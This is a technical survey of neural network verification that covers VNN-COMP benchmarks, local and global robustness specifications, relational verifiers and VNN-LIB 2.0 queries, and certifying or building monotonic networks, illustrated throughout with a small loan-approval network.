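*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues describe their benchmarks in enough detail to count them by class. An instance is one property of one network.

| Class of specification | Benchmarks 2025 | Benchmarks 2026 | Instances 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 7 | 8 | 975 |
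| Robustness to a meaningful change, such as camera movement or rewording | 3 | 3 | 1,252 |
| Other conditions on inputs and outputs | 4 | 4 | 336 |
| Several classes in one benchmark | 3 | 3 | 376 |
| Stability or safety of a controlled system | 2 | 2 | 92 |
| Artificial problems for comparing or testing verifiers | 3 | 3 | 192 |
| No description in the competition report | 3 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 25 | 30 | 3,618 |

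Local robustness accounts for 28% of the benchmarks in 2025 and 27% in 2026, making it the largest class among benchmarks with a known specification. The true share is probably higher, because two of the mixed benchmarks include robustness properties and one benchmark without a description concerns malware classification, where local robustness would be a natural choice. The class of meaningful changes has the most instances, but only because a single benchmark about sentences supplies 1,080 of them.

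All ten of the described benchmarks in 2026 that involve classifying images or detecting objects start from particular images. Eight allow small changes to the pixels, and the other two allow a camera movement or a slant of the picture.

Local robustness is widely used mainly because any labelled image yields a property automatically. A script reads the image, lets each pixel value vary by up to ε in either direction, and requires the network to output the known label. The traffic-sign benchmark combines three networks, three images for each and five values of ε to get 45 properties. The test images used for the table of certified accuracies supplied 60,000. By contrast, the ten ACAS Xu properties had to be written by people who understood what a collision-avoidance system should do. Local robustness also gives researchers a single score, certified accuracy, for comparing training methods.

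### Results on image classifiers in 2026

The competition measures how many problems verifiers can solve, not how robust the networks are. For several benchmarks, the proposers removed easy images.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two networks, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, that sort photographs into 100 classes. It excludes every image that a basic bounding method could already certify. Of the 200 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and refuted 33, while Vibecheck proved 125 and refuted 33. The basic verifier SuperSimple found all 33 counterexamples but proved nothing, as expected after this filtering.

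The benchmark named after the verifier CORA uses smaller networks, with 575,000 or 1.1 million parameters, and allows an average of only 30 seconds per instance. It covers handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and a third of its networks were not trained for robustness. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 of the 180 instances, proving 25 and refuting 127. SuperSimple solved only five fewer, because finding a counterexample is often easy when a network is not robust.

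A third benchmark uses the six networks in the table of certified accuracies, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255. Its proposer chose ten instances per network to cover a range of difficulty, including three that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Although these networks were trained for certification, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of the 60 instances in the competition, proving 27 and refuting 11. Vibecheck solved 33, and no other verifier solved more than 20.

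Architecture also limits verifiers. A benchmark for vision transformers, which are built around a mechanism called attention, uses networks cut to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters to make verification feasible at ε = 1/255. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, including the initial weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds and stopped each at 99.4% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images.

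The networks' accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness varied much more. At ε = 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, this standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on ε.

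Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvements in these papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Since the variation between seeds can be larger than these improvements, Le and Cao consider them unconvincing.

This conclusion probably goes too far. Their ten networks had ordinary training, whereas several of the papers they criticise train networks specifically for certification. Kaulen and colleagues repeated certified training with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points. The choice of ε also matters. On MNIST, the average certified share fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, so in this range a difference of 0.001 in how much change a network tolerates shifts the share by about 30 points. The networks with certified training tolerated changes more than 40 times as large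 on most images.

For networks with ordinary training, a robustness result applies only to one particular set of weights. Anyone who retrains the network has to verify it again, even if its accuracy has not changed.

### When the right answer changes within the range

Local robustness specifications assume that the correct answer at x stays correct everywhere within distance ε, but verifying the formula does not test this assumption. The counterexample at ε = 0.15 was an applicant with income 0.45 and debt 0.55. It is reasonable to refuse a loan to someone whose debt exceeds their income on the bank's scales, so the specification is arguably at fault rather than the network.

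A large enough ε makes the requirement impossible to meet. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, any image can turn into a uniform grey. No network can then be robust at both a cat picture and a dog picture, because the same grey image would need both labels. The same conflict arises whenever two inputs with different labels are no more than 2ε apart.

Developers usually keep ε small. They can compute the distances between differently labelled examples and choose ε below half the smallest one, so that no input is required to have two labels. A person would hardly notice a change of 1/255 or 2/255, so the original label still applies. But small bounds exclude many of the changes that occur in real images. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, so rotations and other meaningful changes need their own specifications.

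Using a single ε for all inputs causes a further problem. Any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others has a decision boundary, and applicants within ε of that boundary, such as applicant D, whose income barely exceeds the debt, cannot be robust. A certified accuracy below 100% therefore does not always indicate a defect.

### Which errors matter

The standard robustness property treats all misclassifications alike. Seshia and colleagues object that some matter more than others, and that an attack's relevance is doubtful when its effect on the whole system is unclear.

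The formula can partly accommodate this, since a developer can restrict T(x) to the dangerous wrong labels. The query then has fewer alternatives, which makes the property easier to prove. Qin and colleagues' limit on the expected distance between labels, described in the previous section, is a more gradual version of the same idea.

Both solutions lose part of the appeal of local robustness, because a person has to decide which confusions are dangerous. The danger may also depend on the situation. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may be harmless at 100 metres and fatal at ten, though the label is "pedestrian" in both cases.

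### Inputs outside the test set

The guarantee for a certified test image covers only inputs close to that image. A new photograph will almost never lie within 2/255 of a test image, so the proofs do not cover it.

If the test images are a random sample of what the network will receive, certified accuracy estimates the share of future inputs on which the network will be both correct and robust. With 10,000 images and a certified accuracy of 66%, the sampling error is about one percentage point either way. The estimate fails if the network starts receiving different kinds of images, and it does not identify the future inputs on which the network will not be robust.

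Another option is to run the verifier on each new input as it arrives. The correct label is unknown then, so the verifier has to check the weaker property that Le and Cao use, which requires only that the decision stay the same. The system could then treat any decision without a proof as unreliable. This would catch fragile decisions but not confident mistakes such as the approval of applicant A. A complete verifier can take more than 1,000 seconds on one small image, so a verifier in a moving car would have to use faster, looser bounds, which cause more false alarms. Guaranteeing robustness in advance for unseen inputs requires global robustness, which compares pairs of inputs across the whole input domain.

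## Robustness over all inputs and other comparisons between runs

The obvious way to define global robustness is to require the same class for any two inputs in the domain D that are close together:

for all x, x′ ∈ D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

No useful classifier satisfies this. The loan network approves an applicant from group 0 with income 0.51 and debt 0.50, but refuses one with income 0.49 and the same debt. It also approves at an income of 0.501 and refuses at 0.499, and such pairs exist however small the distance between them.

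On a connected domain, where a path joins any two inputs, only a network that gives every input the same class can satisfy the property. Any other network gives different classes to some pair of inputs. If a path between them is divided into steps no longer than ε, the two ends of at least one step must have different classes, and those two ends violate the property.

The real loan applications form two separate pieces, because g is either 0 or 1. So a network could satisfy the definition by approving everyone in group 0 and refusing everyone in group 1, but it could not treat two applicants from the same group differently. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of two earlier verification methods, which compare only inputs from the same category and so count any change of class within a category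 as a violation.

### Bounding how much the scores change

One solution is to compare scores, which change gradually, instead of classes, which jump. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, take the following version from a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues:

for all x, x′ ∈ D: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ β

Here β is the largest permitted change in any score. In the loan network, suppose g stays the same while income and debt may each change by up to ε. Then i − d changes by at most 2ε. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each score changes by at most 2ε, and the network satisfies the property with β = 2ε.

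The decision can still change, but only for applicants near the boundary. The difference h1 − h2 moves by at most 2ε, so the decision cannot change for anyone whose scores differ by more than that. With ε = 0.05, a bank that sees a gap of 0.2 between a new applicant's scores knows that the decision is locally robust. The bank needs only one proof in advance, instead of a run of the verifier for every new applicant.

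For a classifier, β has no natural unit. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged but makes β ten times as large. The property is better suited to networks whose output is a physical quantity. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

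A Lipschitz bound limits the change in proportion to the distance:

for all x, x′ ∈ D: ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖∞

For the loan network, K = 2 if g stays the same. A single K gives a limit of β = Kε for every ε. The reverse does not hold, because a network's output could stay within β over the distance ε and still change by the full β over a much shorter distance. Every ReLU network has some finite K, so the specification has to include a specific value. That value must be large enough for the steepest part of the domain, even if the network is much flatter elsewhere.

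### Letting the network be unsure

Another approach keeps the comparison of classes but exempts inputs near the decision boundary. In 2021, Klas Leino and colleagues added an extra output, written ⊥, that means "not robust here". If F is the network with this output, the requirement becomes:

for all x, x′ ∈ D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥ or F(x) = F(x′)

The network answers ⊥ whenever its two highest scores are too close together, with a threshold that depends on its Lipschitz constants. The loan network can meet this requirement for ε = 0.05 by answering ⊥ when its scores differ by 0.05 or less. An approved and a refused applicant then have score differences more than 0.10 apart, so the two applicants cannot be within 0.05 of each other. Of the four applicants in the previous section, only D, whose scores differ by 0.04, no longer gets a definite answer.

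The new network still approves applicant C, whose difference is 0.08, although changing income and debt by 0.04 would change the original network's decision to a refusal. After such a change, the new network answers ⊥. If the bank wants every definite answer to be locally robust in the original network, it must raise the threshold to 0.10, and C then gets ⊥ too. In either case, the bank must separately limit the share of ⊥ answers, because a network that always answers ⊥ meets the requirement.

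Athavale and colleagues use the network's own confidence instead of an extra output. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its chosen class, computed from the scores with exponentials. Their 2024 definition is:

for all x, x′ ∈ D: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > τ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The definition requires the network's confidence to exceed the threshold τ only at x. If a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and a tiny change makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence, the network violates the property at τ = 0.8. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this too strict for systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person. They also require conf(f(x′)) > τ, which makes the definition symmetric. The dog picture then causes no violation, because the system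 would not act on the answer "cat".

Confidence depends on the scale of the scores. The loan network's scores never differ by more than 1.1, so its confidence never exceeds about 0.75. At τ = 0.9, it satisfies both definitions for every ε because neither applies to any applicant. Multiplying its scores by ten changes no decision, but confidence then exceeds 0.9 whenever the original scores differ by more than 0.22. With g fixed, the 2024 definition now holds only up to an ε of about 0.11, and the symmetric one only up to about 0.22.

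Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass vacuously in this way, but reply that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that other research deals with matching confidence to accuracy. One of their own results looks like a vacuous pass. For a network that predicts credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and report that it is robust at 0.75 for all input distances. If the distance is unlimited and any input has confidence above 0.75, the network can be robust only if it puts every other input in the same class. The counterexamples prove that the network uses both classes, so its confidence presumably never exceeds 0.75.

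### Checking pairs with a verifier for single runs

Self-composition turns each of these definitions into a property of one doubled network. The verifier still needs a way to restrict the inputs to permitted pairs and to compare the outputs. Many verifiers accept only a separate range for each input, which cannot express "x′ is within ε of x". Boetius and Leue solve this with two small auxiliary networks, whose weights they set by hand. For the limit on score changes, the construction works as follows:

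1. The verifier varies an input x within the domain and a change t, each component of which lies between −ε and ε. These are ordinary ranges.
2. The first auxiliary network turns x and t into the pair x and x + t. If x + t falls outside the domain, it moves the value back to the edge. This takes only minimum and maximum operations, which ReLUs can compute, since max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + b.
3. Each member of the pair goes through its own copy of the original network.
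4. The second auxiliary network computes β minus the largest difference between corresponding scores. The result is zero or more exactly when the pair satisfies the property.
5. The verifier checks whether this one number is at least zero for every x and t.

Suppose the loan network has ε = 0.02 and β = 0.04. If x has income 0.51 and debt 0.50, and t lowers income by 0.02, the scores are 0.01 and 0 in one copy, and they are 0 and 0.01 in the other. The largest difference is 0.01, so the final number is 0.03. The least favourable pairs, in which income rises by 0.02 and debt falls by 0.02, give 0, so the property holds.

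The combined network satisfies its property if and only if the original satisfies the comparison, because the auxiliary networks compute their functions exactly. For a Lipschitz bound, the verifier varies x and x′ independently over the whole domain. The first auxiliary network passes them on unchanged, and the second computes K‖x − x′‖∞ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞. The rule for ⊥ contains "and" and "or", which become minimum and maximum. Monotonicity and fairness between individuals can be encoded the same way. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but they point out that α,β-CROWN already accepts networks with such branching structures.

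Confidence is harder to encode because it involves exponentials. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built the doubled network in the verifier Marabou, which handles only piecewise linear functions, so they approximated the confidence with 35 straight segments. They ran a separate query for each class i, searching for a pair of inputs where the network confidently assigns x to class i but assigns x′ to another class. With three classes, the approximation can be off by about 0.17, so certifying a network at a confidence of 0.90 requires a proof at 0.73. The error grows with the number of classes.

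The 2026 method replaces the confidence condition with a linear one, which requires the highest score to exceed the second highest by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) (2.2 for τ = 0.9). Every input with confidence above τ meets this condition, but with more than two classes, some inputs below the threshold also meet it. The verifier therefore checks more pairs than necessary, but its proofs remain valid.

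### Why separate copies give loose bounds

A verifier that bounds the two copies separately does not use the fact that their inputs are nearly equal. Over the whole domain, the approve score h1 lies between 0 and 1 in each copy, so subtracting the ranges only shows that the difference lies between −1 and 1. For ε = 0.02, the scores actually differ by at most 0.04. Splitting the domain into small pieces would help, but cutting each input's range into 50 parts produces 2,500 pieces for two inputs and over 300 million for five.

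Methods that express bounds as linear functions of the inputs keep more information, but they still lose some at each ReLU that may be on or off. Athavale and colleagues demonstrate this by feeding the same input to two copies of a network with two ReLUs, so the outputs are identical. One ReLU can be on or off, so the method adds an error term for it in each copy. It treats the two errors as independent, so it can only show that the outputs differ by at most 1.

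The remedy is to track the difference between each unit and its twin in the other copy. In the loan network, i − d differs between the copies by at most 0.04. If the inputs of twin ReLUs differ by Δ, their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ. The approve scores therefore differ by at most 0.04, and proving this requires no splitting. In the example with identical inputs, every difference stays zero. In 2022, Zhilu Wang and colleagues published an "interleaving" twin encoding that links the copies unit by unit in this way.

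The bounds are still not exact when Δ may be positive or negative. If Δ lies between −0.04 and 0.04, the possible pairs of Δ and output difference form two triangles that meet at the origin. Any convex region that contains both triangles also contains impossible points. At Δ = 0, it includes an output difference of 0.02, although equal inputs always produce equal outputs.

Fukuda and colleagues apply branch and bound to this problem with a tool called SABRE, which splits on the sign of Δ instead of the sign of a unit's input. Each case then involves a single triangle, which needs no wider enclosure. In their small example, splitting an ordinary unit leaves the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting a difference raises the lower bound to −0.067.

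SABRE is sound but incomplete, because this kind of splitting cannot settle every problem. Even if one unit's input is known to exceed its twin's by exactly 0.04, the outputs may differ by 0.04 (if both inputs are positive), by 0 (if both are negative) or by something in between.

TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale and colleagues, also tracks differences. It represents x and x′ as a shared point plus two independent offsets of at most ε/2 each, which covers exactly the pairs that lie in the domain and differ by at most ε in each input. When it splits the problem, it divides the ranges of the shared point and the offsets, so the resulting pieces overlap slightly and no pair is missed. Cutting the income range at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair with incomes 0.51 and 0.49.

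### Networks verified by 2026

According to Boetius and Leue, verifying global robustness was infeasible with the tools available in 2017. The 2024 method handled networks of up to 50 neurons. The table gives the lowest confidence thresholds at which TwoSafe proved, within two hours, that a network met each of the two confidence-based definitions. The thresholds tested were between 0.6 and 0.99, but not every network was tested at every threshold.

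| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | 2024 definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 tool succeeded only on the bar exam network. On the others, it ran out of time or memory, or reported false counterexamples.

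A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. TwoSafe took almost two hours on ACAS Xu at the lowest thresholds, but only seconds on the larger activity network. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, and bounds loosen from layer to layer. The activity network's developers also trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier.

The choice of definition can affect whether a verifier reaches a verdict. For the activity network with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved in 11 seconds that the network satisfies the symmetric definition, but reached no verdict on the stricter 2024 definition. At τ = 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric definition, and this counterexample also violates the 2024 definition.

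The "global" proof for ACAS Xu covers only the region of properties 1 and 2, where the intruder is distant and much slower. An ε of 0.001 in rescaled units corresponds to about 60 feet of distance and a third of a degree of angle.

Fukuda and colleagues tested the limit on score changes on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. RaVeN, an earlier tool that tracks differences but does not split, solved 115 of them. The next two columns show how many more problems splitting solved.

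| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Added by splitting ordinary units | Added by splitting differences (SABRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

Even with SABRE, about 60% of the problems remained unsolved. Splitting differences also did worse than ordinary splitting on CIFAR-10. The shortfall came from the smallest distance, ε = 1/256, where SABRE solved 5 additional problems and ordinary splitting solved 16. At ε = 3/256, SABRE was ahead by 8 to 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when the inputs are very close, the differences are already small, so splitting them gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many ReLUs that could be on or off, and each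 split resolves only one of them.

The image problems are called global, but each covers only pairs of images in a box around one seed image, where every pixel stays within 12/256 of its value in the seed. Each problem compares two runs, but over a domain scarcely larger than that of a local robustness query.

### Two copies in VNN-LIB 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that it therefore cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling, and that it has no way to refer to hidden neurons. To compare two runs of a network, users had to merge two copies of it into one network file. The file did not mark the two halves as the same network, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one half in the other.

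Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list on 14 December 2025. A query now declares its networks before it states any constraints. After a line with the version number, the query for the loan network with ε = 0.02 and β = 0.04 could look like this:

```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output P real [2]))
(declare-network loan2
  (equal-to loan)
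  (declare-input B real [3])
  (declare-output Q real [2]))

; income [0] and debt [1] lie between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)
             (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= B[0] 0.0) (<= B[0] 1.0)
             (>= B[1] 0.0) (<= B[1] 1.0)))

; both applicants belong to the same group [2]
(assert (or (== A[2] 0.0) (== A[2] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[2] B[2]))

; income and debt each differ by at most 0.02
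(assert (and (<= (- A[0] B[0]) 0.02) (<= (- B[0] A[0]) 0.02)))
(assert (and (<= (- A[1] B[1]) 0.02) (<= (- B[1] A[1]) 0.02)))

; violation: a score differs by more than 0.04
(assert (or (> (- P[0] Q[0]) 0.04) (> (- P[1] Q[1]) 0.04)))
```

The correct answer is "unsat". The last line tests only whether A's scores are higher than B's, which is enough because the verifier may swap the two applicants. To check the obvious definition from the start of this section, one would replace the last line with this:

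```
(assert (and (> P[0] P[1]) (<= Q[0] Q[1])))
```

The answer is then "sat", for instance with incomes of 0.51 and 0.49 and debts of 0.50.

The statement "equal-to" means that both declarations refer to the same file, so the verifier can share bounds between the copies. The statement "isomorphic-to" is for comparing networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network and a retrained or compressed version of it. A query can also name the values of a hidden layer and constrain them, which helps with networks that encode an input and then decode it.

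The word "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the result may not hold for the deployed program. A query could instead specify a machine format such as 32-bit floating point. This could change the verdict here, because some pairs reach the limit of 0.04 exactly and a rounding error could push them over it.

Roy and colleagues also give the language a formal semantics, which defines precisely what each query means mathematically. They wrote the grammar, the type rules and the semantics in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks that the definitions fit together. The semantics still depends on ONNX, the standard file format for networks, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of convolution, a basic operation in image networks, which the ONNX documentation describes in one sentence without a formula. Version 2.0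 therefore lists what a network format must define and leaves the definitions to the format.

A verifier can support the new language without supporting comparisons, because the standard lets it declare that it accepts only queries about a single network.

### Pairs of images

For the loan network, "all inputs" is a sensible domain, since almost any combination of income and debt could belong to a real applicant. For an image classifier, it means every possible array of pixels, almost all of which look like random noise.

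A proof over this domain would cover every real photograph, but it would require the network to behave well on static too. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it may be two nearly identical arrays of static that the network classifies as "cat" and "dog". The developer would learn nothing about photographs from such a pair. The activity network has a milder form of this problem. Its domain lets 561 sensor values vary independently, although a single moving body could not produce most of the combinations.

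The definitions that exempt unsure networks partly solve this problem. Boetius and Leue suggest that the version with ⊥ may suit some applications better because it tolerates a lack of robustness on images that are only noise. However, the network must answer ⊥ or have low confidence on those images, and training on photographs alone does not ensure either.

The other option is to restrict the domain to images that the network could plausibly receive. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require particular behaviour outside that set, but they note that the set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute, a collection of small regions around the training images, leaves the same gaps as local robustness.

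## Monotonicity

A network is monotonic if a larger input never produces a smaller output. For the bank, this means a stronger application never gets a worse result. Like global robustness, monotonicity compares two runs, but the inputs may be any distance apart.

An applicant has several numbers, so "larger" needs a definition. A partial order ranks some pairs of inputs and leaves others unranked. The bank could write x ⪯ x′ when x′ has at least as much income as x, at most as much debt, and the same group label. If one applicant has both more income and more debt than another, neither ranks above the other. Seshia and colleagues also put an order on the outputs and require:

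for all x, x′ ∈ D: if x ⪯ x′, then f(x) ⪯ f(x′)

In the loan network, f can be the score difference, i − d − 0.1g, which satisfies the property. It can also be the decision, with "refuse" ranked below "approve". A network that refuses everyone satisfies this formula, but useful classifiers can too, because the decision may jump at the boundary as long as it jumps upwards. Useful classifiers cannot satisfy the obvious definition of global robustness.

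### One input, several inputs and a given point

Monotonicity is usually expected for only some of a network's inputs. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han et al., 2020) calls a network partially monotonic if raising the chosen inputs, while the others stay fixed, never lowers the output. In one of the paper's datasets, on loan defaults, monotonicity is expected for five of the 28 inputs. The predicted risk should never fall as bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio rise, and never rise with credit score, length of employment or annual income.

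A network that is monotonic in each chosen input separately is also monotonic in all of them together, as Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*. Raising several inputs together gives the same output as raising them one at a time, and no single step lowers the output.

This shortcut fails around a single given input. Liu and colleagues call a network f individually monotonic at x if lowering one or more of the chosen inputs, with the others fixed, never raises the output above f(x). Since f(x) is known, this is a trace property, like local robustness. Suppose a network with two inputs gives 1 at (1, 1), 0.5 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 at (0, 0). Starting from (1, 1), lowering either input alone to 0 lowers the output, but lowering both to 0 raises it.

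Liu and colleagues found such a case in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida. The predicted risk of reoffending was monotonic when they varied four features, such as the number of earlier convictions, one at a time, but not when they varied several at once. A check over the whole domain would have caught the fault. In the small example, the step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) already breaks the rule.

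### "All else equal"

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the property for income takes four constraints. Let A and B be the inputs of two copies of the loan network, and P and Q their scores:

```
; B has at least as much income as A
(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))

; all else equal: same debt, same group
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))
(assert (== A[2] B[2]))

; violation: the score difference falls
(assert (> (- P[0] P[1]) (- Q[0] Q[1])))
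```

The correct answer is "unsat", because the score difference rises with income when debt and group are fixed. Without the two middle constraints, the answer becomes "sat". For example, in group 0, an applicant with income 0.5 and no debt has a score difference of 0.5, while one with income 0.6 and debt 1 has −0.4. The first applicant should score higher, so the error is in the formula.

The definition Boetius and Leue published in 2023 has this fault. It is meant to require that an output not increase when input i increases. But its set of input pairs only requires the second input to be at least as large as the first in coordinate i. It leaves the other coordinates unconstrained, as does the auxiliary network that generates the pairs. If the output is the loan network's "refuse" score and input i is income, the two applicants above violate the formula because this score rises from 0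 to 0.4.

The formula also requires applicants with equal incomes to have equal scores, because each has at least as much income as the other. Only networks whose scores depend on income alone can therefore satisfy it. A proof of the formula would still imply the intended property, but a verifier would refute the formula for almost every useful network. One can correct the definition by generating the debt and the group label once and passing them to both copies.

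The meaning of even a correct formula depends on which inputs the network has. The loan-default data contain both annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. If income doubles while the ratio stays fixed, debt doubles too. "More income, all else equal" then compares a person with someone who has proportionally larger debts, unlike the comparison in the loan network.

### Verifying a trained network

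Ordinary training does not reliably produce monotonic networks, even when the underlying relationship is monotonic. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a network to predict cars' fuel economy, which should fall as weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises. For up to half of the data points, they found another input that violated monotonicity when paired with that point, and on another dataset the share reached 98%.

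One way to verify monotonicity is to check the sign of the derivative. If the output's derivative with respect to income is never negative, the output never falls as income rises. The verifier can then search over single inputs instead of pairs of inputs. In the loan network, the score difference equals h1 when the first unit is on and −h2 when the second is on. Its derivative with respect to income is 1 in both cases, so the network is monotonic in income.

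For a larger network with one hidden layer, whose unit k has incoming weights wₖ, a constant bₖ and an outgoing weight aₖ, the derivative with respect to input j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σₖ zₖ aₖ wₖⱼ

where zₖ is 1 if unit k is on and 0 if it is off. Liu and colleagues look for the input that makes this sum smallest. This is a mixed integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver can stop early if it proves that the minimum is at least zero. With 100 hidden neurons, verification took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer, but Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 whole-number variables.

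"Certified Monotonic Neural Networks" handles deeper networks by splitting them into two-layer blocks and proving that each block is increasing. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since composing two decreasing blocks also gives an increasing network. To obtain networks that pass, the method adds a penalty for negative derivatives to the training objective. If verification fails, it makes the penalty ten times as strong and trains the network again.

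A check that takes much less computation is to multiply the weights along every path from a monotonic input to the output. If no product is negative, the network is monotonic. However, one of the networks that Liu and colleagues certified had negative products on 42,972 of 100,000 paths, so it would have failed this check.

The other way is to compare pairs of runs directly, using two copies of the network. Raising income by t raises the input of the loan network's first unit by t and lowers that of the second by t. ReLU is nondecreasing, so h1 cannot fall and h2 cannot rise. A verifier that tracks differences between the copies can therefore prove the property without splitting the problem into cases.

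A general solver may need far longer. Sivaraman and colleagues report that finding the worst violating pair for one input of the fuel-economy network took 48 minutes. They avoid this search by correcting predictions instead of verifying the network. For each new input x, a solver finds the highest output among all inputs that rank at or below x, and the system returns that value. Suppose a network values a three-room house at $300,000 and an otherwise identical four-room house at $280,000. The corrected price of the larger house is at least $300,000.

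This correction guarantees monotonicity for any network, because raising x only adds candidates to the search. The correction takes a few seconds per prediction on the fuel-economy data, and longer for larger networks. The deployed system must also include the solver, which may be acceptable for pricing a house but hardly for controlling a vehicle.

### Building monotonicity into the architecture

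A designer can avoid verifying monotonicity by using a network that is monotonic by construction. If all weights are non-negative and all activation functions are increasing, increasing an input never decreases the output. The designer reverses the sign of any input that should lower the output. Inputs with no monotonicity requirement can have unrestricted weights in the first layer.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that with ReLU, this construction can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. It cannot represent a credit score that rises quickly at low incomes and then levels off. Bounded activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, remove this limit, but they make training harder and also bound the network's output.

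Davor Runje and Sharath Shankaranarayana proposed a solution in 2023, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises. They start with a convex activation function ρ(z), such as ReLU, and derive from it a concave reflection, −ρ(−z), and a bounded function. Each layer divides its units among the three functions.

Sartor and colleagues proved that networks can approximate any monotonic function without bounded activations. Four layers with non-negative weights are enough if the activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection. They also found that ReLU alone is enough if the weights are non-positive. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a weight of −1 in both layers, and the two sign reversals cancel, so it never decreases. It equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot do.

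Deep lattice networks, introduced by Seungil You and colleagues in 2017, use lookup tables that interpolate between their entries. Such a table is monotonic if its entries are in the right order. Sivaraman and colleagues criticise these tables as rigid, and Liu and colleagues report that the tables need many parameters. On COMPAS, the lattice network had 31,403 parameters, compared with 23,112 for the certified network that Liu and colleagues built.

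### The cost in accuracy

Sartor and colleagues compared several methods on the same datasets. On the blog data, they measured each method's error in predicting how many comments a post would receive.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan default accuracy | Blog error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 |
| Ordinary ReLU network, certified after training | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.159 |
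| Non-negative weights and sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 |
| Three activation types (2023) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.154 |
| ReLU with a switch based on each weight's sign (2025) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 |

The differences are small, especially on the loan data, where all five methods are within 0.3 points of each other. The simple method with sigmoids does about as well as the more elaborate ones. These results give little reason to prefer verification after training, at least for tabular data with a few monotonic inputs.

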